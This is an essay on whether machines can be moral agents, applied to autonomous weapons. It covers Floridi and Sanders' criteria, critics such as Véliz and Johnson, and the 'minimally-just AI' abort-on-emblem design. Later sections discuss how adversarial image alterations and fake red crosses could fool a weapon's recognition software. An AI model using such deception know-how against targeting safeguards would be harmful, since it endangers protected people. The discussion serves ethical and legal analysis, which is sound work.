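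An ethically blind weapon is not to blame for killing a family, but Allen and colleagues point out that this gives potential victims too little protection. They conclude that such a machine must be aware of possible harms and choose its actions accordingly. The alternative is to reduce its autonomy, which Wallach recommends when the decision is whether to kill. In the 2013 talk, he said that machines must not make decisions that result in human deaths, because they are unpredictable, people cannot fully control them, and it is hard to say who is responsible for their actions. So Wallach, one of the two people who developed the idea of functional morality, does not regard it as a qualification for a lethal weapon.

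### Graff's argument that nobody can codify moral sensitivity

Graff (2024), a philosopher at Utrecht University, doubts that engineers could raise a machine's sensitivity far enough. Graff sets consciousness aside and asks only whether a machine could reliably do the right thing, that is, choose one of the morally acceptable options. For the sake of argument, Graff assumes that people agree on which options those are. A good record could be luck, so to count as reliable, the machine would also have to do the right thing in new situations and show signs that a real capacity lay behind its choices. Graff calls such a machine morally competent.

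Moral competence requires moral sensitivity, which Graff describes by drawing on John McDowell, Martha Nussbaum, David Wiggins and Stuart Hampshire, four philosophers influenced by Aristotle. It is a practical skill, which Nussbaum compares to playing jazz. It is also rather like perception, since a good person often just sees that something matters, as you recognise a friend without working out who it is. Nobody can write it down in full, and McDowell argued that however carefully someone drew up a moral code, applying it mechanically would seem wrong in some cases. Nussbaum's explanation is that rules can only cover features that recur, while some of what matters, such as the history of a particular friendship, happens once.

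This is a problem for machines that follow coded rules. Such rules have the form *F₁, …, Fₙ → A*, meaning that if a situation has features *F₁* to *Fₙ*, the machine should do *A*. Graff imagines a care robot whose elderly patient refuses to take his medicine. Whether the robot should tell his family depends on how clearly he is thinking and whether his relatives are overbearing. The programmers could add a feature such as "the family is appropriately concerned", but then they would need rules for recognising appropriate concern. People show it in their tone of voice, how often they visit, and countless other ways.

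Many people also have poor moral sensitivity, yet we trust them with serious decisions. Graff replies that we can correct people by pointing out what they overlooked, and that we don't give moral tasks to someone who never responds to correction. Engineers can correct a rule-based machine only by adding another rule, which fixes one fault without improving the machine's general sensitivity.

### Is the law of war a restricted domain?

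Graff still sees a use for machines in restricted domains where somebody can list nearly all the features that might matter morally and state without exceptions how they matter. Graff offers two rough guides for finding such domains. The decision should belong to public morality, where people act for a public body and personal ties should not count, and it should not be one where we want officials to use discretion.

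Disaster triage, which means rationing scarce treatment among many casualties, seems to pass, since most countries already use checklists or decision trees for it. The Dutch childcare benefits system did not pass, as the tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud between 2004 and 2019, mostly over innocent paperwork mistakes. This happened partly because officials relied on checklists and algorithms and had too little freedom to look at each case.

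Graff does not apply these guides to war, but the law of war clearly meets the one on public morality. Soldiers act for a state, and a pilot who spared a convoy because her cousin was driving would fail in her duty. States have also written the rules down, which Lin and colleagues thought would make programming easier, at least in theory. Danielson thought Arkin's work on military robots had an advantage because it can avoid disputes between ethical theories by using rules that countries have agreed on.

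War seems more like the benefits office in the discretion it requires. Commanders must judge whether an attack is proportionate, and people can surrender in so many ways that a programmer would have the same trouble with surrender as with appropriate concern. Lin and colleagues accepted that people would disagree about how to interpret the law in particular situations. Allen noted that Arkin could treat the rules as known and fixed only by limiting the robots to a well-defined battlefield and to enemies they could identify.

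The law of war is therefore too mixed to count as one domain. Some of its rules, such as those protecting hospitals on an agreed list, come close to meeting Graff's conditions. The whole task of defending a ship against missiles may meet them, but judging surrender and proportionality in a town does not.

Graff's conditions still leave some room for functional morality. Operational morality requires designers to foresee the situations a machine will face, but Graff asks them only to list the relevant features. Twenty yes-or-no features can combine in more than a million ways, so a triage program can handle a patient whose combination of injuries nobody imagined. The gun in the town could also handle unforeseen situations if nothing mattered except where its rounds would fall, how many people were there and what the incoming object would hit. It would fail when something not on the list mattered,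 such as the blood the drone was carrying.

Graff also allows other reasons to outweigh the guides. Driving may call for discretion, for example, but self-driving cars could still be worth having if they prevented enough deaths. Defenders of autonomous weapons can make the same argument if the weapons would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do.

### Learned sensitivity

Engineers don't have to write rules for moral sensitivity if a machine can learn it. Moor suggested that a machine might acquire ethical insight by having a neural network, which is software that picks up patterns from examples, trained for the purpose. Networks learned to recognise faces even though nobody had codified how to do it. In a small early experiment that Graff describes, the philosopher Marcello Guarini trained a network on the moral judgments of 60 college students, and it extended them to new cases with some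 accuracy.

Graff's answer draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who pointed out that any finite set of examples fits indefinitely many patterns. Children learn the pattern their teachers intend because they share their teachers' biology and upbringing, which Wittgenstein called a form of life. A network shares neither and may learn a pattern that strikes us as absurd. Researchers have made an image classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon by changing the picture in ways no person would notice. A care robot trained to keep a patient away from gluten might instead have learned to keep him away from anything shaped like bread, and nobody would discover the error until gluten-free bread became available. A weapon trained in a region where only fighters drove pickup trucks might do well there but attack farmers who drive them elsewhere.

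More training examples would help, but Graff thinks they help less with morality than with pictures. The relevant information can come through several senses and from shared memories, so it is hard to put into a training set. Society also keeps producing situations that no training set contains.

Delphi, a system trained on people's moral judgments that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, had some of these faults. In the Carnegie Council podcast *Any Progress in Building Moral Machines*, Colin Allen recalls that Delphi labeled mashing potatoes "violently" to feed one's children wrong, but genocide acceptable if it saved a certain number of people. Allen concludes that a machine needs both learned reactions and explicit principles for checking them.

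Graff objects that a hybrid of rules and learning has the problems of both. If the rules take priority, they have to cover everything that matters, and if the learned reactions take priority, we have to trust them. This is too pessimistic for a weapon, because a rule that only forbids things can be useful without being complete. A fixed boundary, for example, would limit the damage from a bad learned judgment, although it would not protect people inside it.

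The point about correction holds up less well today. Graff wrote that we cannot ask a network to imagine a situation from someone else's point of view. Language models now give relevant answers when asked to do this, though these answers may not reflect what governs the models' actions. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* proposes building correction into military robots as "machine guilt", an internal state that prompts a robot to revise how it represents the world after doing wrong.

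Such a robot would first have to detect that it had done wrong. Allen wanted machines to retrain their reactions after causing harm, but acknowledged that the harm may not become apparent until much later. In war, it may never become apparent. A drone that destroys the taxi and the convoy may return with no information about who was in the taxi.

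## Moral agency without a mind

Wallach and Allen did not require a machine to have a mind, but their functional morality still involved some ability to assess moral considerations. Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders, researchers at the University of Oxford, required neither. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), they argue that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. They call this "mind-less morality".

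Floridi and Sanders wanted a broader concept of moral agency partly because so many people shape a program, from its first programmers to the maintenance staff who alter it years later, that the harm it causes often can't be clearly traced to any one person. If only people can be moral agents, an investigator has to keep looking for the person who caused the harm, and there may be no such person. Floridi and Sanders thought we should be able to say that the program caused it.

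### Levels of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders think that whether something is an agent depends on how we describe it, so they begin by specifying what an observer can see. An observable is a variable of a stated type together with the feature it represents, such as a number representing a vehicle's speed. A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables.

Suppose three people are discussing a car. The owner mentions the alarm and the garage, a mechanic mentions the replacement engine and the worn leather, and an insurer mentions the price of spare parts. Each describes the same car at a different level, and none of them is wrong. A buyer who asks about everything the owner and the mechanic mentioned is using a lower, more concrete level, because it includes both of theirs.

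Alan Turing treated intelligence in a similar way in 1950, using a test instead of a definition. He limited what a judge could observe to a typed conversation and asked what a machine would have to do to pass as human at that level.

### The three criteria

At any given level, a thing has a state, which is the current value of all the observables, and a rule that takes it from one state to the next. If it is in state *s* and receives input *i*, the rule *f* gives its new state *s′*:

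*s′* = *f*(*s*, *i*)

A thing is an agent at that level if it meets three criteria:

- Interactivity: the thing and its surroundings can act on each other, so some inputs change its state and some of its changes produce an output.
- Autonomy: it can change state without any input. Floridi and Sanders call this an internal transition.
- Adaptability: its interactions can change the rule *f* itself, so the same input in the same state may later have a different result.

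Autonomy in this sense is even weaker than the roboticist's version, and a clock has it. Adaptability is much harder to meet and, of the criteria, depends most on the level of abstraction.

Floridi and Sanders illustrate this with Menace, a machine that the computer scientist Donald Michie made out of matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. Each of about 300 positions has its own box of coloured beads, which stand for the possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position and plays that move. If Menace loses, the operator removes one bead for each move it made. For each move, the operator adds one bead of the same colour after a draw and three after a win, and eventually Menace stops losing.

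Someone who watches a single game sees Menace respond and choose its moves, but cannot see it learn. Over a tournament its play visibly changes, so at that level it is adaptive and therefore an agent. If the observer can also see the beads and read the operator's instructions, the number of beads in each box becomes part of Menace's state. Because the rule for adding and removing beads never changes, Menace is not adaptive at this level, so it is not an agent. Floridi and Sanders think the tournament level suits most modern software, because users cannot read the code.

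### Moral agents and the threshold

Floridi and Sanders define a moral agent as any agent whose actions can cause moral good or evil. They imagine security footage of two carers, H and W, looking after hospital patients. Both respond to a patient's condition, make decisions using old and new information, and change their methods when a treatment fails. Then H kills a patient and W cures one. One carer is human and the other is a machine, but the footage does not show which. If the human counts as a moral agent on the basis of what the footage shows, the machine does too.

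A critic could say that the recording leaves out something only the human has. Floridi and Sanders consider four candidates:

- Goals would not separate the two, since machines can pursue goals.
- Intentions are hard to verify from outside, and we need to know about them only when we ask whether an agent deserves blame.
- Freedom, in the sense they think sufficient, means that the agent could have acted differently had it chosen differently, and they think an adaptive machine meets that condition.
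- Responsibility is the one they take most seriously, and they answer it by separating it from accountability.

To tell good agents from evil ones, they use a threshold function *T*, which turns the values of all the observables into a single value, and a tolerance *τ*, which people agree on beforehand. An agent is morally good if at all times

*T*(*o₁*, …, *oₙ*) ≤ *τ*

and evil if any of its actions breaks this limit. For an email filter, *T* could be the percentage of messages it sorts wrongly. For a hospital thermostat that monitors patients, it could be the distance between their actual and their desired well-being.

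For a weapon, *T* might be the number of civilians killed for each enemy soldier killed. Analysts could sometimes work that out after a battle, but somebody would have to choose the tolerance, and two decent commanders might disagree about it in the case of the taxi. The result also depends on what the observables leave out. A drone that fired at a school bus and missed would stay within this limit, because the ratio counts only deaths. Floridi and Sanders leave the tolerance to human ethical judgement, so the formula applies a moral judgement that people have already made.

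### Accountability and responsibility

An agent that is the source of something good or bad is morally accountable for it. To be responsible for it, and so deserve praise or blame, the agent must also have the right intentional states. Floridi and Sanders agree that blaming a piece of software would be ridiculous, but they deny that morality consists only of praise and blame. Parents correct small children long before they hold them responsible. A search-and-rescue dog can save a life while it thinks it is playing a game. Oedipus, in the Greek story, tries hard not to kill his father but does so without knowing who the man is, so he is accountable for the killing but not responsible for it.

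People can correct or remove an accountable machine without blaming or punishing it. Floridi and Sanders suggest three increasingly severe measures, modelled on what societies do to people who break the rules. People can monitor and modify the machine, move it to a disconnected part of the network, or delete it without a backup. Antivirus programs already offer their users much the same choices.

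Most people do not use the word "accountable" this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that responsibility and accountability are intertwined and sometimes overlap. When we call an officer accountable for a strike, we normally mean that she has to answer for it. An army that called its drone accountable for a family's death would be correct in the 2004 sense, but relatives might reasonably think that somebody had answered for the death when nobody had.

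### A landmine, a homing missile and a learning drone

A landmine is interactive, since a footstep sets it off and the blast affects its surroundings. An ordinary mine is not autonomous, because it does nothing until it is triggered, but a mine with a timer that disarmed it after ninety days would be. Neither kind is adaptive, because a mine explodes once and cannot learn to distinguish a soldier's step from a child's. A mine is not an agent at any level of abstraction an army is likely to use, and we hold the people who laid it responsible.

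A heat-seeking missile is interactive and autonomous, because its motor burns out and its self-destruct clock runs whether or not it has a target. But its guidance rule stays as the factory set it. A pilot who watches the missile swerve after one flare and ignore the next might think that it had learned. The manufacturer would know that the program compares each heat source with a stored value, and that only the missile's state had changed. The missile is therefore at most an agent at the level of what the pilot can observe.

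Suppose a drone adjusts its targeting software after every mission, using analysts' verdicts on its strikes. It is interactive and autonomous, and its response to the same kind of vehicle may change over several missions. Since it can also kill, it is a moral agent, at least at the level of commanders who see its missions but not its code. At the level of its engineers, it is like Menace, because a fixed procedure is changing some stored numbers.

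Under the three criteria, the learning drone qualifies as a moral agent even if it has no information about civilians. A drone that checked every strike against the law of war would not qualify if its rules never changed. If an army took the sensible precaution of freezing the learning drone's software before sending it out, the drone would stop being a moral agent but would still attack the same convoy beside the same taxi. The criteria therefore do not measure whether a machine is fit to decide whom to kill, and they would make a poor minimum standard for weapons.

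They do pick out something that matters to inspectors, because once a drone changes its own rules, last month's tests no longer show how it will behave, and somebody has to keep monitoring it. If it wrongly kills the taxi driver, the army can retrain it, ground it or erase it without first finding out who was at fault. That is useful, but armies already withdraw faulty shells without calling them moral agents. A guard dog is a closer comparison. If it bites a child, the handler may retrain it or have a vet put it down, and a court can decide separately whether the handler was negligent.

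### Agency that depends on the observer

Many readers will object that a manufacturer cannot make a drone a moral agent by keeping its code secret. Floridi and Sanders reply that analysts can compare levels of abstraction by how informative and coherent the resulting descriptions are, how well they explain what happens, and whether they fit the evidence, so the levels are not arbitrary. But these criteria don't select a single level for the drone. A commander who wants to predict its next mission should study its record, while an investigator who wants to know why it fired should read the code. *Levels of Abstraction and Morality* (2012), a critical essay on this work, argues that there are no natural levels, and that the one Floridi and Sanders use for moral agency is too artificial and simple.

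However, the same problem arises for people. Suppose neuroscientists could completely describe a soldier's learning as changes in the connections between her brain cells that follow fixed laws. At that level of description she would not be adaptive either, but hardly anyone would conclude that she was not a moral agent. So the critic can't just say that the drone is only following its program, and has to point to some other difference between it and the soldier, such as that she acts for reasons.

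### Keeping the designers in view

The method of levels can also support the opposite conclusion. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, distinguish the user's view of an artificial agent from the designer's and ask whether the agent can modify the table that controls it. If it cannot, the designer can see that it differs from a human agent. They conclude that such an agent is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. Some agents might be able to rewrite the whole table and have versions of learning and intentionality. Even if such an agent met the 2004 conditions, its designer would still have a strong moral responsibility.

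Weapons show why they care about this. A company that chooses to sell a drone able to rewrite its own targeting rules shouldn't escape blame just because it can't predict which rules the drone will have next year. Floridi and Sanders could accept this, since they give the machine no responsibility and can leave all of it with people. The remaining disagreement is partly about the term "moral agent" and partly about whether designers can always bear the responsibility, a problem known as the responsibility gap.

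Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), objects to separating the machine from its makers in the first place. Johnson breaks the standard account of agency down into five conditions:

1. There is an agent with internal mental states, including an intending to act.
2. There is an outward event, such as a movement of the agent's body.
3. The internal state causes that event.
4. The event has an effect.
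5. The effect is on a patient, which it can help or harm.

Computers plausibly meet the last four conditions. They fail the first because they have no mental states, and even if we described them as having some, they would still lack an intending to act, which comes from an agent's freedom. Johnson therefore calls computers moral entities but not moral agents. A landmine, once laid, works as mechanically as a falling rock, but people intended it to do what it does. Johnson wants to morally evaluate the designer, artefact and user together, and considers a level of abstraction irrelevant to moral agency if it leaves out the people. Brey (2014) similarly proposes calling such artefacts "moral factors", a term for anything with moral implications in a network of people and things.

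Johnson's view seems better than the 2004 view for present weapons. An inquiry into the taxi driver's death would examine the drone's software, the company that wrote it and the commander who drew the kill zone, and would not need to call the drone an agent. Johnson's view is weaker as a claim about every possible machine. Johnson writes that computers will remain products of human behaviour and decisions however independently they operate. But soldiers are also partly products of their parents, schools and drill sergeants, and they are still moral agents.

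Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue that an artificial agent cannot be responsible because its designers made it the way it is, which they liken to manipulating a human being. Gudmunsen (2025), in *Designing responsible agents*, compares this argument with the main theories of responsibility and concludes that people could design a responsible agent, though some theories would make it much harder than others. If Gudmunsen is right, being designed does not by itself rule out a machine as a moral agent.

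### Does moral agency need consciousness?

Himma's *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* starts from the standard view that moral agents can freely choose their acts and know right from wrong. Knowing right from wrong involves having moral concepts, grasping basic principles, noticing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in clear cases. Himma thinks both capacities presuppose consciousness, although it isn't on that list. The paper argues that moral agents are accountable in the ordinary sense, and that praising or censuring something makes sense only if it can feel states such as pride and shame.

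Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, criticises Floridi and Sanders more directly. In *Moral zombies* (2021), she imagines creatures that behave exactly like us but feel nothing. They give to charity, break promises and apologise without guilt or sympathy. Véliz argues that they would not be moral agents, because nobody who has never felt pain can understand what it means to hurt someone. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour only because they have felt some other pain. In her view, a machine without feelings can have values at most as items on a list with numbers attached.

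Véliz also rejects the split between accountability and responsibility. A tornado is the source of the harm it does and moves without human help, but neither fact is evidence of agency. Véliz argues that calling something a moral agent already implies that we can hold it responsible. Véliz also worries that people who design and deploy harmful software will escape blame if the public blames the software. This is a good reason to be careful with the word "accountable", but it doesn't show that machines could never be moral agents. A society might have to divide blame between a machine and its makers, as it does between a soldier and her commander.

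One of Véliz's examples is a killer robot that cannot become a pacifist, however terrible the results of its actions. Véliz wrote that we can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with reasons. Language models have weakened this point, as they weakened Graff's point about correction, because they often change their answers when a user gives them a good reason. Véliz could still say that the reason doesn't matter to the model, and more evidence about its behaviour would not refute that.

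In a doctoral thesis, Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that consciousness is not a condition of moral agency. The argument, called the Epistemic Challenge, runs roughly as follows:

1. People competently judge which other beings are moral agents.
2. They do so without knowing whether those beings are conscious.
3. Therefore consciousness is not a condition of moral agency.

Gudmunsen considers two objections. The first is that we may well know that other humans are conscious. The second is that a concept can have conditions that are very hard to check. For example, people could recognise gold for thousands of years without knowing anything about its atoms, but its atoms are what make it gold. Gudmunsen responds by restricting the argument to non-humans, whose consciousness is much harder to establish. This answers the first objection but seems less successful against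 the second, partly because there are few non-humans that everyone agrees are moral agents, so it is hard to show that our judgements about them are competent.

Semler argues more persuasively by asking what a little felt pain would add. Having been sad does not let you understand severe depression, and we know it is wrong to hurt an octopus although we cannot imagine what its pain is like. If one of the zombies injures somebody, and can explain why it acted, say why the act was wrong, and offer the victim compensation, Semler sees no clear reason why its lack of feeling should stop us from holding it responsible. Véliz's answer is that these explanations only imitate moral understanding, but she would have to say what is missing without simply repeating that it is the feeling.

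Neither defence saves the 2004 theory, because both philosophers still require mental states. Gudmunsen holds that a moral agent must have intentional states, respond to moral reasons and be autonomous in a way that lets it be responsible, and that no artificial agent yet qualifies. Semler regards the criteria of interactivity, autonomy and adaptability as a major revision of the concept that needs its own justification.

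Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, keeps something like the split between accountability and responsibility. Semler calls agents that can act wrongly without being fit for blame deontic moral agents. But these agents must still be able to act intentionally, and Semler argued that the language models of the time could not, because they lacked mental states. A learning drone that only adjusted numbers would fall far short of this requirement.

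DeBaets (2014), in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, also argues that moral agency does not require humanlike consciousness, but that it does require a body, learning, empathy and an orientation towards the good. Empathy here means recognising that others have needs of their own, which a machine might do by measuring signs of stress. DeBaets does not count a robot as a moral agent if it only follows rules and breaks down when they conflict.

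There are good arguments that moral agency is possible without feeling, but not that it is possible without any inner states. Whether a decision to kill requires a mind is a separate question, because an agent could be responsible for its acts and still be the wrong one to make that decision.

### Five things on three scales

The table compares five things on the scales of Moor, Wallach and Allen, and Floridi and Sanders. The rule-checking weapon has software like Arkin's ethical governor, with fixed rules. The language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running code or sending messages.

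| | Moor | Wallach and Allen | Floridi and Sanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Ethical-impact agent. Disputed: its makers designed the harm into it, so it could be an implicit unethical agent, like the spam zombie. | Operational morality at most. Disputed: it can do only one thing, but it works unsupervised wherever people walk. | Not an agent, because it cannot change its own rule. |
| Autopilot | Implicit ethical agent. | Functional morality. Disputed: it has considerable autonomy but almost no moral sensitivity. | Not an agent if its control rules are fixed. Disputed: one that retuned itself in flight could look adaptive to a pilot but not to its engineers. |
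| Rule-checking weapon | Explicit or implicit. Disputed: Formosa and Ryan class Arkin's governor as an early explicit agent, while Dyrkolbotn and colleagues class a vehicle fitted with it as implicit. | Functional morality in a narrow domain. Disputed: it is sensitive only to what its rules mention. | Not an agent, because its rules stay fixed. DeBaets also denies full moral agency to robots that only follow rules. |
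| Language-model agent | Explicit ethical agent. Disputed: it can weigh moral considerations in many situations, but Semler denies that language models respond to moral reasons, and Véliz thinks an explicit agent would need feelings. | Functional morality. Disputed: it picks up many moral considerations in text, but its autonomy depends on its tools and supervision. | Moral agent at the user's level. Disputed: what it reads changes how it acts, but at the engineers' level that text is part of its state and the rule is fixed. |
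| Human soldier | Full ethical agent. | Full moral agent, high in both autonomy and sensitivity. | Moral agent, and normally responsible as well as accountable. |

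## Weapons at the two lower grades: fixed limits and automatic restraint

Armies already field weapons that attack without a final human decision, and all the well-documented ones belong to Moor's two lower grades. These weapons do not reason about civilians. People restrain them by setting limits in advance on where they may attack, for how long and against what.

### Limits on place, time and target

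An ordinary landmine has only one limit, its position, and it can kill a farmer decades after the war. Some newer mines destroy themselves or stop working after a set number of hours or days. That makes them implicit ethical agents for one norm, that a weapon shouldn't stay dangerous after the fighting ends.

The ship's defence gun, with its minimum target speed and blocked firing angles, is an implicit agent too. A person also decides when it operates. An interviewee in Ethik und Militär's *If you do without superior technologies you forgo the ability to act* describes a frigate under attack from missiles flying just above the water. The crew see the missiles so late that the defence system assesses the threats and assigns weapons by itself. It does this only because the commander has deliberately switched it on.

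A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until it finds a target. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, finds and attacks radar transmitters (InternetUA, *Без втручання людей*, 2026). Its main restraint is the type of target. This restraint is partly physical, since a school bus, for example, emits no radar signal. But the Harpy cannot tell from the signal who is standing next to the radar. Weapons that target people have no comparable signal to rely on. The philosopher Miller (2025) cites a UN report according to which a Kargu 2 drone tracked and attacked soldiers in Libya in 2020 without human intervention.

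With some drones, the pilot picks the target and software steers the last stretch, even if the enemy jams the radio link. Defense and Munitions describes a 2026 demonstration in Florida in which one soldier assigned three targets and authorised the strikes, while software from the company Auterion flew the drones and guided them in. Such drones are semi-autonomous under the American definition, because a person chose each target. That human choice is their main restraint, and it stops working when the link fails, because nobody can then call the drone off if a child walks up to the target.

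Two drones from 2026 went further and picked their own targets. In a January demonstration, a small BAE Systems drone flew over a Swedish test range, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped explosives on it. InternetUA reports that people set the mission's limits and kept a pilot on standby but didn't use him. Amir (2026) reports in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the limits included a map drawn by people. That makes the drone an implicit agent with regard to the map. Its ranking measured military value, which does not protect bystanders.

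The other drone was Russian and killed three civilians. On 6 July it flew at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, where its software was meant to find propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise. It missed them and hit a wall. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026) reports that investigators found a cheap Nvidia computer in the wreckage but no antenna, so no operator could have intervened. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that they could also read the recognition software, because nobody had encrypted it. The drone's limit on target type was there to make it hit the tanks, and nothing in the reports suggests any limit meant to protect people, so it was probably only an ethical-impact agent.

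Fixed limits are also only as good as the information used to set them. In February 2026 an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 165 schoolgirls. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons learned from the Minab school strike* cites reports that internal American investigations traced the strike to outdated data, which had led people to identify the school as a military base. A weapon with a stored map of protected sites would have made the same mistake if its makers had drawn the map from the same data.

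### Minimally-just AI

One remedy is for the weapon to check again when it arrives. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose this under the name of minimally-just AI, or MinAI. Jai Galliott worked on military ethics at the University of New South Wales, and Jason Scholz ran an Australian defence research centre. Their weapon would work as follows:

1. People choose the target and send its details to the weapon.
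2. As the weapon approaches, it searches the area the strike would affect for anything on a short, fixed list: protected symbols such as the red cross, protected sites, signs of surrender, and people who are out of the fight.
3. If it detects something on the list that nobody expected to be there, it abandons the attack, follows a preset fail-safe procedure and records what happened.
4. Otherwise it carries on.

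The weapon can't pick a different target or start an attack of its own. A drone that abandons an attack can fly home, but a missile in its last seconds has to come down somewhere, so its makers would have to plan a safe place for it to fall.

Galliott and Scholz contrast minimally-just AI with maximally-just AI, which would work out everything that is permitted and required, including when it ought to kill. They regard Arkin's ethical governor as the most advanced attempt at a maximally-just system. In *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021) describe the minimal machine as making "life" decisions and the maximal one as making "life and death" decisions.

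Galliott and Scholz prefer the lower grade mainly because it needs less interpretation. A machine that judged proportionality would have to estimate the casualties, put a value on the target and compare the two, and a mistake at any step could lead it to permit a killing. They worry most about how such a machine would handle conflicts between interests. A minimal machine only has to recognise a few things, and its mistakes are less dangerous. If it misses a red cross, the strike people had already ordered goes ahead, as it would have without the software. If it detects a red cross that isn't there, the army loses a chance to attack.

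Galliott and Scholz also have practical reasons for preferring minimal systems. People find it hard to question or explain what a complex neural network does, and a cheap, disposable weapon may not have room for the computers a maximal system would need. Operators who let a machine make their difficult decisions may also get worse at making them. Galliott and Scholz therefore think we have a moral duty to build minimal systems, while building maximal ones would be at best beyond the call of duty.

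The proposal fits much of what is known about how armies kill civilians by accident. Devitt and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 2,000 civilian casualty incidents, which found that human error caused the vast majority. Some attackers missed signs that civilians were present, and others mistook civilians for fighters. American forces hit a hospital in Afghanistan in 2015, and a Saudi-led coalition hit several in Yemen, although the hospitals had reported their locations and displayed an emblem. Most of the Yemen attacks were short-notice strikes, which leave less time to check a list of protected places.

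Minimally-just AI also avoids much of an objection that Miller raises against more ambitious machines. Miller argues that a computer cannot recognise moral properties such as innocence, and can only follow physical stand-ins, such as the colour of a uniform. Nobody has found stand-ins that reliably match the moral properties. But the red cross is a stand-in that states created so that a soldier could recognise a protected building without judging anyone's innocence. Surrender is harder to recognise because people improvise the signs.

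On Moor's scale, a weapon with this software is an implicit ethical agent, since its designers decided in advance what should stop it. By Dyrkolbotn and colleagues' stricter test, it is implicit only for the norm "never continue after detecting a red cross". The manufacturer could promise that the weapon would follow this norm, but not that it would never hit a building with a red cross on it, because recognition software can miss a muddy sign while working as designed.

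### The convoy case with automatic restraint

Minimally-just AI assumes that people choose the target, but nobody did in the original convoy case. Suppose instead that an operator sees the convoy on a video feed, selects it and then loses the radio link. This drone is semi-autonomous, so Galliott and Scholz's design doesn't establish which grade a machine needs before it may choose its own targets, although engineers could add the same check to a drone that does.

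As the drone closes in, it might detect things the operator had missed. It would break off if one of the vehicles was an ambulance with a red cross on its roof, or if the crews had climbed out under a white flag. It would not break off for the taxi driver, who has no emblem and isn't surrendering, or for the people in the apartment building. If the blast would reach the hospital, the result depends on whether the commander knew the hospital was there. If she did, the harm isn't unexpected, and the design leaves the decision to her.

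The drone also can't weigh the harm that could result from holding fire. Suppose the convoy is carrying rockets that will hit a village that night. A single ambulance at the back would stop the drone from attacking any of the trucks, whereas a commander might wait for the ambulance to fall behind or use a smaller weapon. Galliott and Scholz accept that the maximal system has the advantage of ensuring that a morally required attack takes place.

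Real strikes show the same gaps. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker who had loaded water jugs into his car, along with nine other civilians. No emblem or white flag was present, so a weapon searching for them would probably have found nothing. In April 2024 Israeli forces hit a convoy that carried the markings of the charity World Central Kitchen. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, which discusses both strikes, points out that aid organisations use many logos besides the emblems in the Geneva Conventions. A weapon built to recognise only those emblems could have missed the charity's markings.

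### Fake emblems and altered images

An enemy who knew about the safeguard could paint a red cross on an ammunition truck. Galliott and Scholz reply that this would be perfidy, which the First Additional Protocol prohibits. Strictly, perfidy means feigning protected status to kill, injure or capture an enemy. Painting the truck only to save it would break a separate ban on misusing the emblem. Some fighters might still do it, even though it is illegal in either case.

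They reply, more convincingly, that a fake emblem is conspicuous, so surveillance can spot it and an army can ask the Red Cross whether the site is genuine. If it isn't, the emblem is no longer unexpected, and the commander can order the strike anyway. This works for a depot that has had a false red cross on its roof for a week, but not for a truck whose crew unroll a painted sheet as the drone approaches. The truck gets away, and if this happens often, commanders will be tempted to switch the safeguard off, which would endanger real ambulances.

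Authentication might help. *A next generation protective emblem* proposes an emblem that machines could detect at several frequencies, with encryption to make it harder to forge. The Red Cross is leading work on a digital emblem, according to GZERO Media (2026).

Someone could also deceive the software without people noticing. An enemy might use the kind of alteration that made a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon to paint a red cross that only the weapon would detect, or to add marks that look like ordinary weathering but stop the weapon from recognising a real red cross. Galliott and Scholz discuss an experiment in which researchers altered stop signs in this way, and a network classified every one as a 45-mph speed limit sign. A second team showed the same kind of altered signs to a detector, which has to find a sign in a whole scene before labelling it, and the detector recognised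 them every time. The first team had made the network's task unrealistic by cropping the pictures by hand.

That is somewhat reassuring, but it shows only that an attack on one kind of network failed against another. An enemy could design an attack for detectors, and Galliott and Scholz concede that the question needs more research. They want governments to share the software and training images openly for many people to test, though this would also help anyone looking for weaknesses. An invisible red cross is the worse of the two tricks, because it could protect an enemy truck without the operator ever understanding why the weapon turned away. If marks hide a real red cross, the weapon is no worse than one without the software.

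### Surrender without a recognised sign

Devitt and colleagues describe trials in which software identified a person with a white flag, another with his hands behind his head, and two people with their hands up, away from a rifle. They suggest it could also follow a sequence in which someone holds a gun, drops it and raises his hands. A man too badly hurt to raise his arms might give no sign that the software could recognize. The ICRC warns that autonomous weapons that target people directly or have unpredictable effects pose unacceptable risks to wounded and surrendering soldiers.

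The proposed remedy is a beacon or a text message that announces a surrender. Devitt and colleagues think such signals might have saved Iraqi soldiers in the 1991 Gulf War, but note that new laws may be needed to prevent abuse. An army might also keep beacons from its own soldiers to stop them from surrendering. Galliott and Scholz (2020), in *The Case for Ethical AI in the Military*, list this as a possible consequence of their scheme. If the enemy came to expect beacons, a soldier without one could be worse off than before.

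### Careless operators

Operators may check targets less carefully if they expect the weapon to catch their mistakes. Devitt and colleagues set out the possible combinations of what the operator and the machine perceive, and a protected site loses its protection only if both miss it. If the operator misses a fraction *h* of protected sites and the machine independently misses a fraction *m*, then

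fraction of protected sites hit = *h* × *m*

Suppose operators overlook 4 sites in 100 and the machine overlooks a quarter of those. The weapon then hits 1 site in 100 instead of 4. The benefit would disappear only if operators became four times as careless and overlooked 16 in 100.

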